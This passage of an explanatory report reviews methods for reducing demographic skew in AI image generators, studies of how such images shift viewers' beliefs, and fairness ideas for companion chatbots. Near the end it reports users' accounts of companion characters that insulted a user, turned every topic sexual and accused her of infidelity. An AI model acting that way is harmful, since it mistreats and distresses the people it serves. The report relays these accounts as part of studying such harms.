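No single target suits every request. Labour figures are the best target when a picture is meant to inform, as in an article about the nursing workforce. Variety is a reasonable default for "a person", where there is no fact to get wrong. Researchers who test fixes mostly aim for equal shares. Jaiswal and colleagues, for example, allow for uniform, real-world or contextual references when they define bias, but their parity measures treat equal shares as perfectly fair.

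### Letting the user declare a target

Nizam and Davis built a system that makes the choice explicit and works through the prompt alone.

1. The user picks a scope, such as the United States or the whole world, or supplies a target.
2. The language model GPT-4o returns a list of groups with their shares, its sources and a confidence score.
3. If it finds no reliable figures, or the user wants no outside statistics, the system aims for equal shares of the six Fitzpatrick skin types.
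4. GPT-4o writes a separate prompt for each group, and the system divides the pictures among these prompts in proportion to the target.

In the paper's example for "doctor", GPT-4o returned 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. For 50 pictures, that means 27 White, 10 Asian, 3 Black and 10 other. GPT-4o can get such figures wrong, so the system records the sources.

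The researchers set all the targets themselves, so the study does not show which targets real users would choose. They tested a target of equal shares of the ethnic groups for 30 jobs, with 50 pictures per job. With the model Realistic Vision 5.1, the second-lightest skin type fell from 69% to 27% of the people pictured in high-status jobs such as judge and surgeon, while the two darkest types rose from under 2% to 30%. In low-status jobs such as janitor, the darkest type fell from 34% to 18%.

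To summarise the results, Nizam and Davis sorted the people into light, medium and dark skin and calculated

error = sum of (actual share − target share)².

If the target is one third in each band, the error is 0 for a perfect match and 0.67 if everyone falls into one band. A split of 46%, 33% and 21% gives an error of about 0.03.

| Generator | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|
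| Realistic Vision 5.1 | 0.129 | 0.030 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0.147 | 0.013 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

The error fell for every generator, but the table does not show how closely the pictures matched the declared target. For jobs, that target was equal shares of ethnic groups, while the error measures how far the pictures were from equal shares of skin tones. The reported error values are also doubtful. For high-status jobs, the paper reports an error of 0.179 before the change, but the skin-tone shares it gives imply at least 0.227.

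The better test is prompts without usable statistics, where the system aimed for equal shares of six skin types and the researchers also measured skin type. For "a person suspected of a crime" and "a person with a criminal record", each type came within about 2 percentage points of its target.

Earlier methods did worse in the same tests. Fair Diffusion, which Friedrich and colleagues introduced in 2023, pushes the picture towards a chosen group while the generator removes the noise. It lowered the average error from 0.129 to 0.086 but raised the error for low-status jobs from 0.087 to 0.170. EntiGen, which adds phrases to the prompt, overshot, and 93% of the people pictured in low-status jobs had dark skin.

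Nizam and Davis attribute the overshoot to captions. People rarely write that someone has light skin, so a generator learns to respond strongly to words for dark skin and weakly to words for light skin. This explanation is plausible, and captions similarly mention a mechanic's gender mostly when she is a woman. But their system also relies on the generator to follow a description of each group, so it could fail when the generator does not. They also did not check whether naming a group changed the clothes, setting or expression.

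### What the technical repairs cost

Prompts leave the model unchanged, but developers can also try to change the model itself or how it generates pictures, starting with its training data.

The best evidence on how much performance is lost by balancing data comes from models that recognise objects, not from image generators. *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (Hirota, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) started with photographs in which some objects appeared more often with men or with women. Discarding photographs to even this out lowered one model's accuracy score from 66.4 to 58.3, and repeating photographs lowered it to 62.6. Replacing each person with generated women and men, while leaving the rest of the scene alone, kept the score at 66.0 and made the person's gender harder to infer from the model's answers than either kind of resampling did. A generator has to learn what people look like,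 so training it on synthetic people could reduce its performance more.

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL towards a target demographic mix. They had the model generate pictures for 12 combinations of gender and ethnicity across 21 jobs, then trained a small add-on for each combination. For each new picture, the system picks an add-on at random, with probabilities that match the target mix, so no single add-on has to learn the whole mix.

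This also worked well on prompts outside the training set. Across eight jobs and eight descriptions such as "intelligent" and "poor", the standard deviation of the gender shares fell from 40.3 to 2.7, although the add-ons had not been trained on four of the jobs or any of the descriptions. AlDahoul and colleagues also greatly reduced the skew by adding GPT-4 to the process instead, so fine-tuning may not be necessary.

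Other repairs change the prompt's embedding. If one direction in the embedding separates "man" from "woman", software can subtract the part of "doctor" that lies along that direction. In *FairImagen*, Fu and Brown (2025) apply this kind of projection to several attributes at once and add random noise. They report significantly fairer pictures, but moderately lower image quality and fidelity to the prompt. In *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, Kim, Kim and Baik (2026) adjust the embedding while the model is generating the picture. They report fairer results than earlier methods that need no training, with competitive image quality.

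But removing gender from an embedding does not guarantee an even split between men and women, because the generator's default for a genderless embedding may itself be skewed. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, for example, seem to produce more women than men when the prompt is empty.

Debias Anything steers the pictures during generation and leaves the generator's own weights unchanged.

1. The operator describes each group in a sentence, such as "a photo of a young person" or "a photo of an old person", and sets its share.
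2. At each denoising step, a small added network reads the generator's internal activity and predicts what each finished picture will show.
3. The software assigns every picture in the batch to a group so that the batch meets the target. As far as possible, it keeps each picture in the group it already resembles.
4. It nudges each picture towards its group, then repeats the process at the next step.

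d'Audiffret and colleagues compared this with published results for other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using job prompts and a target of equal shares. The others include a 2023 fine-tuning method by Shen and colleagues, DiffLens (2025), which edits features inside the network, and ICM (2026), which also uses labelled data. The discrepancy is the distance from the target. For gender, if it is the usual straight-line distance, 0.564 means a split of about 90 to 10 and 0.200 about 64 to 36.

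| Method | Gender discrepancy | Age discrepancy | Race discrepancy | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 | 120 |
| fine-tuning by Shen and colleagues | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 | 162 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 | 99–120 |
| ICM | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.266 | 115–122 |
| Debias Anything | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.195 | 111–115 |

FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from a reference set. Fine-tuning nearly balanced gender but made FID much worse. The newer methods kept FID about the same or improved it, so a fairer mix of people no longer has to make the images worse. However, the reference sets were debiased too, so some of the improvement may come from the mix of people and not from better images.

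Stronger steering still reduces image quality, as measured by FID (lower is better). On a model that draws only faces, a moderate setting cut the race discrepancy from 0.606 to 0.159, with an FID of 54.2. A stronger setting cut it to 0.008 but raised FID to 58.2. In one set of examples, steering also made every face look straight at the camera, so the researchers added a second term to restore some variety.

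Steering can only produce pictures that the generator can already make. Debias Anything struggled to produce male nurses because they are so rare in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which suggests that the most extreme defaults may be the hardest to correct. That model dates from 2022, and most of the other detailed results above also come from old generators. Outsiders cannot fine-tune current commercial generators or steer their internals, so only the companies know how well these repairs would work on them.

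### Why balancing one attribute leaves others skewed

A set of pictures can be balanced on each attribute and still leave some groups out. A set of fifty white men and fifty Black women is evenly split by gender and by ethnicity but contains no Black men or white women. A developer would have to balance the combinations of attributes, and their number grows quickly. Two genders, six ethnic groups and three age bands make 36 combinations.

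Training data have the same problem. Suppose half the men in a dataset appear with both a dog and a pizza, and the other half with neither. Half the women appear with only a dog, and the other half with only a pizza. Each object appears equally often with men and women, but a model can still identify a person's gender every time from the combination. Hirota and colleagues add that developers can't balance a dataset for attributes nobody has labelled, such as the colours in a picture or how close a person stands to an object.

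Shen and colleagues' method nearly balanced gender but left the age discrepancy at 0.746, almost where it started, though they may not have been aiming for equal ages. Steering can also change other attributes unintentionally. When d'Audiffret and colleagues adjusted how many people wore glasses, the gender mix shifted too, presumably because the model associates glasses with one gender.

A model can show each group in the right proportion and still draw its members alike. Stable Diffusion XL drew almost all Middle Eastern men with beards and traditional clothes, so drawing more of them would mostly repeat the stereotype. To address this, AlDahoul and colleagues fine-tuned a separate version of the model on varied photographs. The average similarity between two Middle Eastern faces fell from 0.61 to 0.41.

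### What pictures do to the people who see them

Several experiments show that skewed pictures can shift what people believe, at least briefly. The largest body of evidence on images and gender comes from *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), a study of ordinary web images. The researchers randomly assigned 423 Americans to look up occupations in Google Images or Google News, or to look up unrelated things such as apples. Those who searched for occupations uploaded a picture or a description of each. Everyone then rated which gender they associated with each occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

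Ignoring direction, these associations were on average 0.06 stronger in the image group than in either other group. That is a small effect on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was larger for some jobs. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 after text searches and −0.62 after image searches.

A separate reaction-time test measured how readily people linked men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group showed a stronger link than the control group, and still did three days later. But the difference between the image and text groups could have been due to chance, and Guilbeault and colleagues call this part of their results only suggestive.

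In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) found that Stable Diffusion drew white men in 85% of its portraits of a financial manager, although only 44.3% of US financial managers are men of any ethnicity. In an experiment, 100 people repeatedly chose which of six real faces was most likely to be a financial manager. At first they picked the white man about 32% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance. They picked him significantly more often after seeing the generated managers, while a control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant increase.

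AlDahoul and colleagues tested whether a more varied set of pictures has the opposite effect. Participants saw six generated portraits and then estimated, for example, what percentage of US accountants are men. Compared with people who saw no pictures, those who saw six men gave higher estimates, and those who saw three men and three women gave lower ones. Ethnically varied portraits also lowered estimates of how many people in a job are white, but all-white portraits did not significantly raise them. Whether a label attributed the pictures to AI or to an artist made no significant difference.

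The study describes the lower estimates as less biased, but they aren't necessarily more accurate. If people treat pictures as evidence about a job, equal shares could mislead them wherever the real workforce is uneven, which is an argument for using real-world shares in pictures meant to inform. Someone who wants pictures to widen people's idea of who could do a job might still prefer equal shares.

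Image generators' tendency to draw attractive people can affect how viewers treat others. Alvero and colleagues asked 570 US adults to judge applicants for a customer service job. Participants who saw several profiles with attractive generated faces among the real candidates advanced 72.5% of the real candidates to an interview, compared with 77.4% in a group that saw only real faces. They also rated the real candidates as less trustworthy, although the qualifications were identical. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

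The researchers chose generated faces for their high attractiveness ratings, which averaged 5.75 out of 7, compared with 2.99 for the real faces. Ordinary generated faces might have a weaker effect. The two sets also differed in polish and demographic mix, so attractiveness may not be the only cause.

Other harms have been argued for but not shown. AlDahoul and colleagues suggest that stereotyped pictures could discourage people from pursuing certain careers, or make them perform worse because they are aware of a negative stereotype, but they did not measure either effect. None of these experiments followed people for more than a few days or showed them the mix of photographs and generated images that they see in daily life.

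No experiment appears to have tested whether companion characters change how users think about women or men. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), three Replika users said they were troubled by men who treated female companions in objectifying or exploitative ways. Such accounts don't show whether the chatbot changes how users treat people. Some users have described harm to themselves. The woman in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* whose gentlemanly book character began to insult her said she was now scared to try another AI relationship.

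### What a fair default could mean for companions

Equal shares make little sense as a target for companion characters. Someone who searches for a mafia boss has already asked for a temperament, and a gentle librarian would be the wrong character. Fairness is easier to apply to what the user hasn't specified, namely how a character behaves in situations its definition doesn't cover and which characters a platform shows first.

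A platform could make every character start out friendly, with no flirting, jealousy or orders unless the character's definition or the user calls for them. Some users would welcome this. One woman in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* complained that her companion turned every topic into something sexual and repeatedly accused her of being unfaithful. In *Fast-Food Intimacy*, users of Soul's AI boyfriend wanted to customise his tone and what he called them.

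No character can be completely neutral, because the model has to give it some manner. A mild, agreeable manner may suit a male character but repeat the stereotype of the accommodating woman in a female one. It could also bore users who came for romance. A more modest rule would be that changing only a character's gender should not change its temperament. Users could still ask for any fantasy, but the rule would also permit a model that makes male and female characters equally possessive.

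Changing the ranking would affect what newcomers see without altering any character. A platform could fill part of its opening page with a varied selection and leave search results as they are. Since a tiny fraction of characters on Character.AI gets most of the interactions, even a small change in placement could matter. One could object that popularity is evidence of what people enjoy, and that a company that demotes popular characters substitutes its own taste for its users'. This objection is more persuasive for search results than for an opening page shown to someone who has not yet expressed a preference.

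A neutral start addresses behaviour that nobody requested, and a new ranking addresses a narrow choice of characters. No study seems to have tested either change on a companion platform.

Asking users directly suits companions better than image generators, because people already expect to make choices when they set up a companion. A short menu could cover romance, jealousy and how quickly the relationship develops, and someone who wants a possessive vampire could ask for one. The answers would have to apply throughout months of conversation. Users would also need to be able to change them at any time, since the woman with the book character, for example, had no reason to rule out insults at the start.
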